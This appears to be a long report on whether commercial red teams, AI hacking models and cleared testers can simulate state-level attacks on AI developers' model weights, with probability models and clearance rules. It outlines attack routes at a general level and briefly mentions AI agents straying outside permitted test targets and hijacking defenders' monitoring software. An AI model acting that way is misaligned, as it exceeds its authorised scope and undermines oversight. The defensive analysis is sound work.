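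Secrecy makes a former operator's experience hard to check. She can't show a client which foreign networks she entered, and a colleague who never entered any can cite the same secrecy to explain his lack of proof. Even Sare, who led the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, had to file a freedom-of-information request for documents about the exercise, and Martelle quotes him as surprised that it had not been fully declassified after more than twenty years.

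No published study appears to compare former state operators with other professional testers on the same target, and there is no public count of how many former agency staff at red-team firms ever ran an intrusion. If former operators did better in such a study, part of the reason could be that agencies recruit talented people, who might have done equally well without the government's training. For now, an agency background is a reason to interview someone. A client could test whether a former operator can still break in by building a practice network that resembles its own and giving her the same few weeks on it as a candidate who never worked for the state.

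## How far commercial teams fall short of top state attackers

A small team of former operators can prove its skill by breaking into a practice network, but whether it can stand in for a foreign intelligence service also depends on how well the client has defended itself. Attackers without secret tools have got deep into military networks, which suggests that an ordinary commercial team is often good enough. But some documented intrusions relied on means that a red-team firm is very unlikely to have.

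### Break-ins with simple tools

The Eligible Receiver 97 exercise, in which an NSA red team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools from the internet, is the best-known evidence that simple means can be enough. Martelle reports that the team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies. The imagined enemy first attacked power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities, then the telephone, fax and computer networks of the military's Pacific Command, and then those of the Pentagon. The team showed that it could compromise the civilian networks, and it penetrated the military ones so thoroughly that it seriously degraded commanders' ability to direct their forces.

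Keith Abernethy, the team's chief targeting officer, later said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side "only played about 30%" of what it could have. We can't tell from his remark what the rest was. It may have been more of the same, which a private team could also have done. But if it was methods that the NSA preferred not to show, the exercise is better evidence of what an agency is willing to do in a practice attack than of what it can do.

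A private team could not have copied the whole exercise. According to Martelle, declassified documents describe a third phase of physical attacks that built on intelligence from the red team's intrusions. Role-players posing as North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included attacks on satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii. The exercise also tested the government's response. A Marine general observed that it was hard to tell crime from a directed attack, so it was hard to decide whether the military or law enforcement should act. An AI developer that finds an intruder in its network may not know whom to call either, and a test without officials can't show how the government would respond.

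The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar weaknesses two decades later. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) covers Pentagon tests of weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. Testers using relatively simple tools took control of systems and mostly stayed undetected, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. A two-person team got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one case, officials had fixed only one of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment.

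Two competent people from a private firm could presumably have guessed the same password, but so could many people with no intelligence background. In February 1998, a few months after Eligible Receiver, real intruders got into Pentagon computers in an incident that investigators called Solar Sunrise. They were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had coached them, though some officials had suspected Iraq. Since teenagers could get into the department's computers, the NSA team's success in 1997 shows mainly that the defences were weak and is little evidence of the NSA's capability.

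For the same reason, a developer can learn only so much from a commercial test. Suppose a private team reaches the weights through a password left in a script. The developer fixes this and hires the team again, and this time the team fails. The developer now knows that its defences stop this team. They might also stop a foreign intelligence service, or they might only just stop six people with public tools, and the test result would be the same. GAO similarly thought that the known flaws in Pentagon systems were probably a fraction of the total, because testers had not examined every system and the tests did not reflect the full range of threats.

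### What a state can add

Gekker and colleagues make the most direct claim that commercial testing falls short, which is that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers. But in their July 2026 agenda, written by people from Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, they say that red teaming that simulates OC3 and some OC4 attackers is generally available, though often expensive.

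This is an expert judgement. Specialists wrote each part of the agenda from their own knowledge and research, and the passage cites no comparison of services. Irregular's commercial interest could have biased the judgement either way. A firm that sells red teaming has reason to call the existing services adequate, but the agenda also proposes a more demanding kind of test, which Irregular could sell too. RAND asked independent reviewers, who knew about the conflict of interest, to check whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

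The claim that firms can imitate "some OC4" attackers matters more to most developers than the claim about OC5, because leading states carry out OC4 operations routinely and reserve OC5 for a handful of top priorities. But the agenda doesn't specify which OC4 attackers firms can imitate.

RAND's 2024 study gives a rough idea of how many methods require a state's resources. It lists 38 ways to attack model weights, of which eight are probably infeasible for attackers at OC1 to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. Most of the others seem open to a commercial team. Some of them are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

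But the experts behind these scores generally assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. If a developer has closed the easy routes, many of the methods a firm could use will no longer work, and the remaining routes are more likely to need one of the eight. RAND also expects states to have methods missing from its list, because states have sometimes used new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

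Operation Triangulation shows how elaborate an attack can be. The Russian security firm Kaspersky discovered it in 2023 on its own employees' iPhones. The attack began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing it to the user, so nobody had to click. It used four zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the manufacturer. The first, in the way the phone handled fonts, let the attackers run their first code. The second, in the core of the operating system, gave them access to the phone's memory. The third involved an undocumented hardware feature of Apple's chips, which they used to get around a protection on that memory. They then opened an invisible web page and used the fourth flaw, in the browser, before installing spyware.

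Kaspersky found traces of the operation going back to 2019 but did not name a culprit. Russia's security service blamed the United States, and Apple denied having helped any government put a backdoor in its products. The case that a state was responsible therefore rests mostly on the resources the attack required. The attackers had found or bought four unknown flaws, understood a hardware feature that Apple had not documented, and accepted that one discovery could make the whole chain useless. Apple has since fixed all four flaws. A private team could in principle buy such a chain, but few clients would pay for one and then use it up in a test. However, Kaspersky detected the attack through suspicious traffic on its own Wi-Fi network, and a commercial team can test that kind of monitoring without a zero-day.

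Other state methods depend more on physical access than on secret flaws. An internal NSA newsletter from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers bound for foreign targets, installed implants and sent the equipment on. An AI developer that receives thousands of servers has many deliveries that could be intercepted this way. A commercial red team could hardly do this to a client's deliveries, because the carrier and the supplier have not agreed to a test. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that tampering with hardware supplies was substantially harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers than tampering with software, since it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a lasting presence.

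Recruiting an insider is less clearly reserved for states. In a 2018 indictment, American prosecutors accused Chinese intelligence officers of working with two employees in a French aerospace manufacturer's Chinese office. One allegedly infected a company computer with malware from his handler. The other, the office's head of IT and security, allegedly warned the conspirators when foreign law enforcement told the company about the malware. A red team can easily persuade an employee to plug in a USB stick, but it would find it much harder to imitate a disloyal head of security, because the head of security is often one of the few people the client tells about the exercise.

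In a study of research know-how rather than weights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level. An amateur can offer an engineer money, but a state may also be able to promise the engineer protection from prosecution, pressure relatives, or place a candidate in a junior job and wait ten years for a promotion. A private team can simulate some of these approaches, but employees may not respond to a simulation as they would to a real threat.

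### The difference in labour

Labour is the easiest part of the gap to quantify. If a firm assigns six testers to a developer for twelve weeks, they put in 72 person-weeks, or about 1.4 person-years. RAND's ceiling for OC4, 100 people for a year, is about 70 times as much. If the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation work for two years, they put in 2,000 person-years, about 1,400 times as much as the private team.

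OC3 is much closer. It allows for ten people working for several months. If "several" means four, that is 3.3 person-years, a little more than twice the private team's effort. A larger contract would close this gap, which fits Gekker and colleagues' view that commercial firms can already imitate attackers at this level.

An OC5 attacker is not necessarily 1,400 times as likely to succeed as the private team. If every person-month of work has the same independent chance, p, of finding a route to the weights, the chance of finding at least one route in n person-months is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table below gives this chance for two invented values of p, one for a poorly defended developer and one for a well-defended one.

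| | Private team | OC4 | OC5, over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 1.4 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Person-months (n) | 16.6 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| Chance of success against weak defences (p = 5%) | 57% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Chance of success against strong defences (p = 0.01%) | 0.2% | 11% | 91% |

Against the weak defences, 70 times as much labour less than doubles the chance of success. This is roughly the situation in Eligible Receiver and the GAO cases, where a few people were enough. Against the strong defences, the private team would almost certainly fail and the OC5 attacker would probably succeed, so the developer could receive a clean report shortly before losing its weights. If every remaining route requires something the private team doesn't have, such as a tampered server, the team's p is zero and hiring more testers won't help.

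Comparing operations by person-years exaggerates the advantage of the larger one. Some steps have to follow one another, and a hundred people can't make an employee open a message any sooner than one person can. Each additional intruder in a network also gives the defenders another chance to detect the intrusion.

In other respects it understates the advantage, because it leaves out the tools and access that a state has already paid for. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, both physical and digital. It also notes that the FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. An organisation of that size can reuse at one company what it learned at another. A valuable developer also has to withstand more than one operation. RAND scores the feasibility of a single attempt, and points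 out that the likelihood of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

Private teams have some advantages over state attackers. They don't have to hide their identity from the police, they can stop once they have shown that a route works, and the client can give them a starting point that a state would have to spend months reaching. Starting there can make up for much of the labour a private team lacks, but it means assuming that the attacker succeeds at the first stage.

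AI may also make headcount a worse guide to capability than when RAND drew up its grades in 2024. Gekker and colleagues write that AI lets attackers find vulnerabilities and launch or scale attacks. If firms and states can use equally good models, each person on both sides will get more done, and the ratio between the two sides' capabilities may hardly change. If a state can afford to run far more copies of a model, the gap could grow even if headcounts stay the same.

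Longer contracts would help with one part of the problem. Gekker and colleagues, who propose government-led testing, suggest that continuous or nearly continuous attacks may be more valuable than periodic ones. They compare this to the American nuclear regulator's practice of keeping at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. A private firm could similarly keep six testers on a permanent contract. They would put in six person-years a year, only about a seventeenth of the OC4 figure, but they would be there during the kind of weekend repair that, in Joyce's account, state attackers wait for.

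### The Pentagon's own red teams

A private team's shortfall matters less when deciding whether it can replace government testers if those testers fall short by a similar amount. Intelligence agencies publish little about their red teams, so most of the evidence concerns the military teams that attack the Pentagon's systems in tests and exercises. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose independent office judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them, has reported on these teams.

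According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the office found that a gap remained between the capabilities of the military's red teams and those of "advanced persistent threats", skilled attackers, often states, who stay in a network for a long time. The red teams had more difficulty getting in than before in some exercises, but the office estimated that foreign attackers were improving at least as fast as the defenders. Executive Gov attributes the finding to the fiscal year 2018 report, which drew on more than 50 assessments with the armed services and combatant commands.

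GAO published its weapons review in October 2018, just after the same fiscal year ended. Together, the two reports show that government testers could take over weapon systems with simple tools and still be less capable than the attackers they were imitating. The same can be true of a private team, so its success against poorly defended clients doesn't show that it is as capable as a state attacker.

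Staffing was part of the problem. DOT&E warned in its fiscal 2015 report that private companies and the military's operational cyber units were hiring people away from the red teams while demand for the teams was growing. Some who left for companies may be among the former operators whom private red teams now advertise. Executive Gov reports that by 2018 DOT&E was working with the military red teams to add personnel and improve their training and capabilities.

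The teams may have improved since the 2018 finding. More recent reports describe shortages among Pentagon testers in general but don't show how well the red teams are doing. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that weapons testers lacked appropriate facilities, tools and expertise for several emerging technologies, including cyber and AI. DOT&E named testing in commercial cloud environments as a challenge in its fiscal 2024 report. This would be a drawback at an AI developer that keeps its weights in a rented data centre, where a private team with cloud experience might well do better.

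DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), urges the Pentagon to invest in recruiting, training and retaining talented people, especially in fields such as cyberspace operations, software engineering and AI. Military red teams have some experience with AI, having worked with DOT&E, national laboratories and others in fiscal 2023 on methods for assessing it. But people who can assess an AI system may not know how to break into the company that trained it.

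In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. Staffing had recovered only to 45 by September, according to a GAO audit summarised in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Remaining staff told GAO that they were responsible for more weapons programmes, often outside their own background. The cuts leave fewer independent people to notice if the red teams become weaker, but they don't show that this has happened, because the office's staff judge the tests rather than carry them out.

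Outsiders will also find the Pentagon's weapons testing harder to follow. Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (August 2026) that the Pentagon was withdrawing the test reports from public view. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has archived the annual reports, so a developer comparing military testers with a commercial firm would still have the older ones but may not see new ones.

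Even good military testers might not be available. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said in September 2026 that the department receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can fulfil (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). She was talking about operations, but tests also require people who can break into networks, and a commander's request for an operation would probably take priority over a private company's request for a test.

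The intelligence-community teams Banerjee and Aarne have in mind could be better staffed and more skilled than the military ones DOT&E described. Gekker and colleagues also think government-run red teaming can provide higher-quality assessments than commercial alternatives when it draws on concrete intelligence. They attribute this advantage to knowledge of real attackers, which doesn't require a huge team. This advantage would be smaller if the agency kept its best tools out of the test.

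No public evidence suggests that a government would spend close to 100 person-years testing one company. The two testers in GAO's example took over a weapon system in about two person-days, far less than the 1.4 person-years in the commercial engagement above. A private team may therefore put in nearly as much labour as a government team, or even more, but both would put in far less than an OC4 attacker.

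## Simulating the tools and access a private team lacks

A client can make up for much of what a private team lacks by handing over what a foreign intelligence service would have to steal, build or wait years for. Gekker and colleagues say no commercial service can fully simulate OC5, so for exercises at that level they recommend giving the team insider credentials, network access that simulates the use of a zero-day, physical access to facilities, and "white-box" knowledge, meaning the code, configurations and diagrams that outsiders don't normally see. Each of these lets the team test the defences behind it, but not the defences it bypasses.

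### What the client can hand over

Suppose the developer that rents space in a data centre hires six former operators to find out how it would fare against a state. The simplest option is to give them an engineer's login, as if a state had stolen the password. This tests what an intruder could reach from one compromised account and whether anyone would notice the odd activity, but not how hard the login would be to steal. The result can also depend on which account the developer chooses, because a recruiter's login may offer no route to the model weights while a cluster administrator's may give direct access. The developer could start the team with an ordinary account and add access when they get stuck, much as testers in regulated finance may receive help partway through a test.

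To simulate a zero-day, the client runs the team's program on a chosen machine, such as the login gateway, as though an unknown flaw had let the team in. The test then shows how far an attacker could get from there. A real exploit may leave traces that the simulation doesn't, such as crashes or malformed requests. To test its alarms as well, the client could leave a published security fix off one machine and let the team exploit the known flaw. This may make the defenders look better than they are, because security software can recognise an attack on a published flaw more easily than an attack on a new one.

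Full documentation replaces the months that a state might spend studying the network. If the team can't reach the weights even with the diagrams and source code, the defences don't depend on keeping the design secret. Source code also makes AI tools more useful. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the security firm XBOW found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, missed 42% fewer flaws than an older model, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code. But documents describe the network as designed, and Joyce's point was that the NSA attacks the network in use, so read access to live configurations would also help. All this information would be valuable to a thief, so Gekker and colleagues ask for rules on sharing it safely.

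The team can't intercept a carrier's shipment, but it can simulate a tampered delivery if the developer lets the team fit a harmless device inside a server that has arrived, before the installation staff unpack it. If the staff and the network monitoring both miss the device, a crude implant would get through. The developer learns less if they find it, because an intelligence service might hide its own implant much better. The data centre's owner has to agree before the server goes into a rack.

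A cooperating insider is an employee who agrees to act as if a foreign service had recruited him. He might approve a request for access to the weights without checking it, to test whether a two-person rule still works when one of the two is disloyal. The head of security, who often knows about the exercise, could play the traitor and pass the defenders' alerts to the team, provided that another executive has the power to stop the test. Using a cooperating insider shows how much damage a recruited employee could do, but not how many employees would accept a foreign service's offer or how long the service would need to find one who would.

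### Exploits found in-house or bought

A firm can also bring a real zero-day, which it might find by examining software that the client runs. AI models have made this easier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to study V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could chain together to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. They reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. A thief who used the chain against an engineer's browser would still have faced Chrome's outer barrier, so a full break-in would have required more than these two flaws.

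The firm could instead buy an exploit from a broker or another researcher. For the stages after entry, a bought exploit proves little more than a simulated one, because both put the team on the same machine. But it also shows that the product is vulnerable and tests whether the alarms detect a previously unknown attack. The client pays a lot for those two results and may be able to run the test only once, because the exploit is no longer useful if the defenders capture it.

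Buying an exploit can also prevent disclosure. A firm that found the flaw itself can report it as soon as the test ends, but a seller may forbid the buyer to tell the software's maker, since a fix would destroy the value of any copies still for sale. The firm would then have to leave its client, and everyone else who runs the software, exposed to a flaw it knows about. A client can avoid this by requiring the team by contract to report every zero-day it uses, though some sellers would then refuse the sale. It is unclear how often red-team firms buy exploits for tests.

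### What an assumed-breach test measures

An assumed-breach test skips the break-in, so it measures only part of the chance of theft. That chance is the product of three probabilities:

P(theft) = P(entry) × P(undetected movement, once inside) × P(removal of the weights, once reached)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose undetected movement has a probability of 0.5 and removal 0.4. An assumed-breach test then measures 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but the chance of entry remains unknown. If that chance is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the overall risk is between 0.02 and 0.18, a ninefold range that the test does not narrow.

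Even with entry assumed to be certain, 0.2 is the worst case only if the attacker, once inside, is no better than the testers. A state may have malware that the client's monitoring doesn't recognise, or know of a flaw in the AI chips' firmware, and these would raise the two later probabilities. If they rose to 0.8 and 0.7, their product would be 0.56.

| Chance of entry | Overall risk from an attacker like the testers | Overall risk from an attacker with better tools |
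|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The starting point also affects the result. A team that begins on an engineer's laptop has to cross most of the network, while a state that enters through a tampered server might land next to the weights and would then be much more likely to move undetected. The client can learn more by repeating the test from several starting points than from the same laptop.

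An assumed-breach test is more reliable for comparing repairs. If the developer tightens its limit on outgoing data and the chance of removal falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the overall risk halves, whatever the chance of entry. So the developer can judge whether a repair was worth its price without knowing how likely a break-in is, at least for attackers who resemble the testers. The new limit might make little difference against a state with a better way of getting data out.

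### What a run of failures proves

In practice, nobody measures a probability of 0.2 directly. Each engagement produces one success or one failure, and the client has to infer the probability from that. A success proves that a route existed, but a failure proves little.

If the team makes five independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, the chance that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.45. So if all five fail, the developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a success chance above about 45% per attempt. If the attempts were assumed-breach tests, the 45% limit applies only to the stages after entry, and with a 0.9 chance of entry, the overall chance of success could still be as high as 41%.

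More attempts lower the limit slowly. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring it down to 10%, and 299 to reach 1%. Twenty-nine consecutive twelve-week engagements would take almost seven years, and the network would have changed by then.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and real ones seldom are. A team that overlooks a backup server in one exercise may well overlook it in the next. Hiring different firms would help, and Gekker and colleagues want exercises to include ways of ensuring that attack strategies vary. Even if the attempts were independent, five failures by a team working at OC3 would put an upper limit on p, the chance of success, only for OC3 attackers and not for stronger ones at OC4.

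### Who gets OpenAI's cyber models

AI models could ease several of these difficulties by finding zero-days that a small firm couldn't afford to look for and by repeating attacks many times. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted organisations access to such models in two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes the company's general models less likely to refuse defensive security work. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models for authorised red teaming, penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI says every organisation approved for Red may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval.

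In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced attack work, such as developing exploit chains, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is based on. That difference reflects fewer refusals more than greater skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits, but GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best on a harder exploitation test with a limit of 300 turns. A private team may therefore benefit more from the fewer refusals than from the special training.

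Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) reports that OpenAI named SpecterOps as one of 16 partners in August. The partners may use OpenAI's models on their customers' systems, but the customers never get the models. In OpenAI's announcement, Jared Atkinson, SpecterOps' chief technology officer, says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts. He was comparing it with older models, not human researchers, and OpenAI is both a customer and a supplier of his firm. In November, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it would bring Daybreak Red to enterprise customers.

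TrustedSec, an American security company, has a clearer link to intelligence work. Its founder, David Kennedy, is a former hacker for the NSA and the Marine Corps, and the firm trains the US military's Cyber Protection Teams. On 8 October 2026, TrustedSec announced that it had joined OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network and planned to use the Blue and Red tiers "where approved". One planned use is to work out how separate weaknesses combine into a route to critical systems, which consultants would then check against the client's real network. The announcement doesn't establish that TrustedSec's testers have used either tier on a client.

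OpenAI has also given a firm that tests OpenAI itself Red access. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Zhang says that his company, Hacktron, will look for flaws in OpenAI's systems, starting with their connections to outside services. Hacktron previously worked in OpenAI's bug bounty programme.

Testing one of OpenAI's rivals this way would be more awkward. A team that used Daybreak Red against Google or Anthropic would be sending details of a competitor's network to OpenAI. OpenAI monitors use of the programme and doesn't promise zero data retention by default. A firm can arrange zero retention separately, but the client would have to know to ask for it. OpenAI can also refuse a firm access, even if the firm has a contract with it.

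OpenAI recommends running these workflows in controlled environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. The advice is sensible, because AI agents have already strayed outside their permitted targets during tests, but a red team's job is to attack production systems. A cautious team could let the model search a copy of the client's software for flaws and leave the live attack to people. The model would then supply exploits but give the team little help with the intrusion itself.

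### Results on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted flaws. "The Last Ones", which SpecterOps helped build, imitates a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. It finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI later claimed seven of ten on "The Last Ones" for GPT-5.6 Sol.

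The scores show a large change within about a year, but ten attempts are too few to tell which of the two models is better. Six successes in ten are consistent with any true success rate from about 26% to 88%. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in AISI's tests.

The ranges are assumed-breach tests without detection. The attack begins once the model has access to the network, and AISI acknowledges that the ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. A score of six in ten therefore does not show that the model could move through a network undetected, and detection would stop many attackers at a well-run AI developer. The Decoder reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

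Models have also found flaws in a system that people rely on. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. A private team could do something similar for the developer in the data centre. The team could also reset the copy and attack it again, so 299 attempts might take days, where human testers would need decades. However, the attempts might not be independent. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. Their warning is about agents that check each other's work, but it presumably applies to agents that attack as well.

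### Agents that imitate state groups

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could perform adversary emulation, including against active defenders. They told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea, using the groups' entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An AI defender got a 30-minute head start to change passwords and tighten settings. The researchers ran ten experiments on an imitation company network and ten on a military one.

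By the authors' count, the attackers succeeded in all ten attempts on the company network and in none of the ten on the military network. The difference lay in how the networks were built. The company network was flat, so attackers who got into one part could easily reach others, and its security tools still had their default passwords. The military network kept its parts separate, and the attackers guessed tens of thousands of passwords there without success. The count slightly overstates the attackers' success, because in one of their ten wins they held only the two firewalls, which falls short of the authors' own definition of a compromise. Ten failures on the military network rule out only a success rate above 26% per attempt, and only if the attempts were independent.

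On the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appear in the catalogue entry for the state group they were imitating. These figures overstate the likeness because some of the techniques, such as scanning a network and guessing passwords, are common to all five groups. All five sets of agents began in the same way. In eight of the ten runs, they also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to issue commands, a technique that isn't in any of the groups' entries.

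The agents did not use phishing emails, custom malware or encrypted command channels, and they did not try to destroy evidence. Those methods are much of what makes a state attacker hard to notice. Even the agents imitating the Russian group, which is known for staying hidden for long periods, searched and guessed as noisily as the rest. A human team with intelligence experience could supply some of the missing stealth, so the agents and the human team may work better together than alone.

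Balassone and colleagues, whose firm Alias Robotics makes the software that ran the agents, conclude that individuals can now act like known state groups. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that an agent can perform many of a group's documented techniques when given entry to a poorly secured network. An agent can't copy methods that nobody has documented.

### When states have the same models

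Private teams may lose any gain they make if states use such models too, and there are signs that states do. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to make their models available on classified systems, and that press reports in June described Anthropic helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. It also cites Anthropic's finding that a group linked to China had used Claude for espionage with little human input. Even a state that the big developers shut out could use freely downloadable models. AISI found in 2025 that these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models and that the gap had since narrowed, although its comparison didn't cover the most recent jumps in capability.

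The effect on a private team depends on how well the client has defended itself. In the earlier comparison, a private team had 1.4 person-years of work and an OC4 attacker had 100. Suppose that models make both sides ten times as productive.

| | Private team's chance of success | OC4 attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defences, without models | 57% | almost 100% |
| Weak defences, with models | almost 100% | almost 100% |
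| Strong defences, without models | 0.2% | 11% |
| Strong defences, with models | 1.6% | 70% |

With the models, the private team finds nearly everything that matters at the poorly defended developer, which closes its gap with the state. At the well-defended developer, both sides improve by the same factor, but the state gains far more because it started with 70 times as much labour. The developer can respond by using models to find and fix its own flaws. If that cut the chance of success per person-month to a tenth, it would cancel both sides' gains.

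A richer attacker can also run its models for longer. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models on AISI's two ranges, found that performance kept rising with the computing power spent on each attempt, with no sign of levelling off. But the relationship was logarithmic, so a hundredfold increase in computing power would yield only twice the gain of a tenfold increase. Extra money may therefore help an attacker less when spent on computing than on staff, though this holds only for the budgets and ranges tested.

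Most of a state's remaining advantage comes from things a better model doesn't give a private team, such as intercepted deliveries, tapped cables and long-placed insiders. Access granted by the client is still the only lawful substitute for most of these. Models help mainly with finding flaws, writing exploits and searching a network, which are also the tasks where a small team runs out of time first.

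Government testers would also bring little of that tooling and access to a domestic exercise. But AI models might make them less protective of their zero-days. If a model can replace a lost zero-day within days, both agencies and private firms have less reason to avoid using real ones in tests.

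## What a security clearance allows in private work

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information if a task requires it. Tasks set by a private company normally don't involve classified information, so hiring testers with clearances would not usually give a developer any of an agency's secret tools or intelligence.

### Three meanings of "cleared"

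The operator who left the NSA after eight years joined a private firm. If the firm tells a client that she is cleared, that claim could mean any of three things.

| What "cleared" may mean | What it shows | What it adds to a private test |
|---|---|---|
| Once vetted | An agency investigated her in the past and found her fit to hold secrets | Nothing |
| Currently eligible | The government still considers her fit, and her present job may require access | Nothing, though she could start a classified task sooner |
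| Authorised for particular secrets | An agency lets her use specific information for a specific task | That information, for that task only |

U.S. federal regulations (eCFR) define an "authorized person" as someone who is eligible for access to classified information, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know. Many former operators meet the first two conditions for years, but the need to know has to come from a government task.

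A client should ask a "cleared" tester when her last investigation took place, who sponsors her now and for what work. If nobody sponsors her, she has been vetted at some point but has no current access to classified information.

### How an American clearance works

A firm needs a facility clearance under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations before its testers can handle classified information. According to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the firm, which can't apply on its own, and the access must serve a need of the US government or a foreign government. Sponsorship can come as early as the bidding stage if bidders have to see classified information to write their bids.

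The government then examines the firm, which must be established under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme need clearances. Foreign ownership, control or influence can disqualify the firm. The rule sets no maximum percentage for foreign ownership, so the government judges whether giving a firm with a large foreign investor access to classified information would be consistent with the national interest. Some such firms can qualify under a special security agreement that reduces the investor's influence. A cleared firm still can't keep classified files in its office until the government separately approves how it will protect them.

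It is hard to predict how long a facility clearance will take. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a recruitment site, that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year, returns 67% of them as incomplete and publishes no processing time.

The testers need personal clearances as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that only an agency can start the clearance process, that the agency typically pays for the background investigation, and that applicants generally must be US citizens. The three clearance levels are confidential, secret and top secret. Information about intelligence sources and methods has its own category with stricter standards, and an NSA hacking tool would probably belong there.

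The need-to-know rule narrows access further. Suppose the NSA holds a secret file on a hacking group that steals AI research. A tester with a top-secret clearance can read it only if her government task requires it, even if it would improve her next commercial test.

The government keeps checking on a tester while she holds a clearance. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, it runs automated searches of records, and she must submit an updated questionnaire every five years. A rule notice in the Federal Register (2020) adds foreign travel and foreign contacts to what cleared contractor staff must report. A tester whose commercial clients have offices abroad could have to file these reports often.

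DCSA also tells contractors that clearances "do not expire", meaning that they have no fixed end date. In industry, however, a clearance generally lasts only while the person works for a cleared contractor and can reasonably expect to need access. The National Academies, an American scientific body, tells its own staff that a clearance ends when the contract does or when they leave the project. If the operator leaves the NSA for a firm with no classified work, she therefore loses her access at once. A cleared contractor that hires her for a classified job can usually accept the NSA's decision without repeating it.

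The firm can lose its clearance too. The government may end the facility clearance if the firm no longer needs access, and the firm must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The firm may not use its clearance in advertising, but it may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so a client could infer the firm's clearance from its job listings.

### British vetting and CHECK

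Britain's system is similar. Security Check (SC) is the usual level for people who regularly work with secret material. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people with frequent access to top-secret material, including staff at GCHQ, and adds a long interview and a closer look at their finances and private life. Both require sponsorship by an employer or government body with a suitable need, so individuals can't apply on their own. A company that holds secret material on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, which also requires a sponsor. British vetting places more weight on length of residence and doesn't generally require citizenship, though particular posts may.

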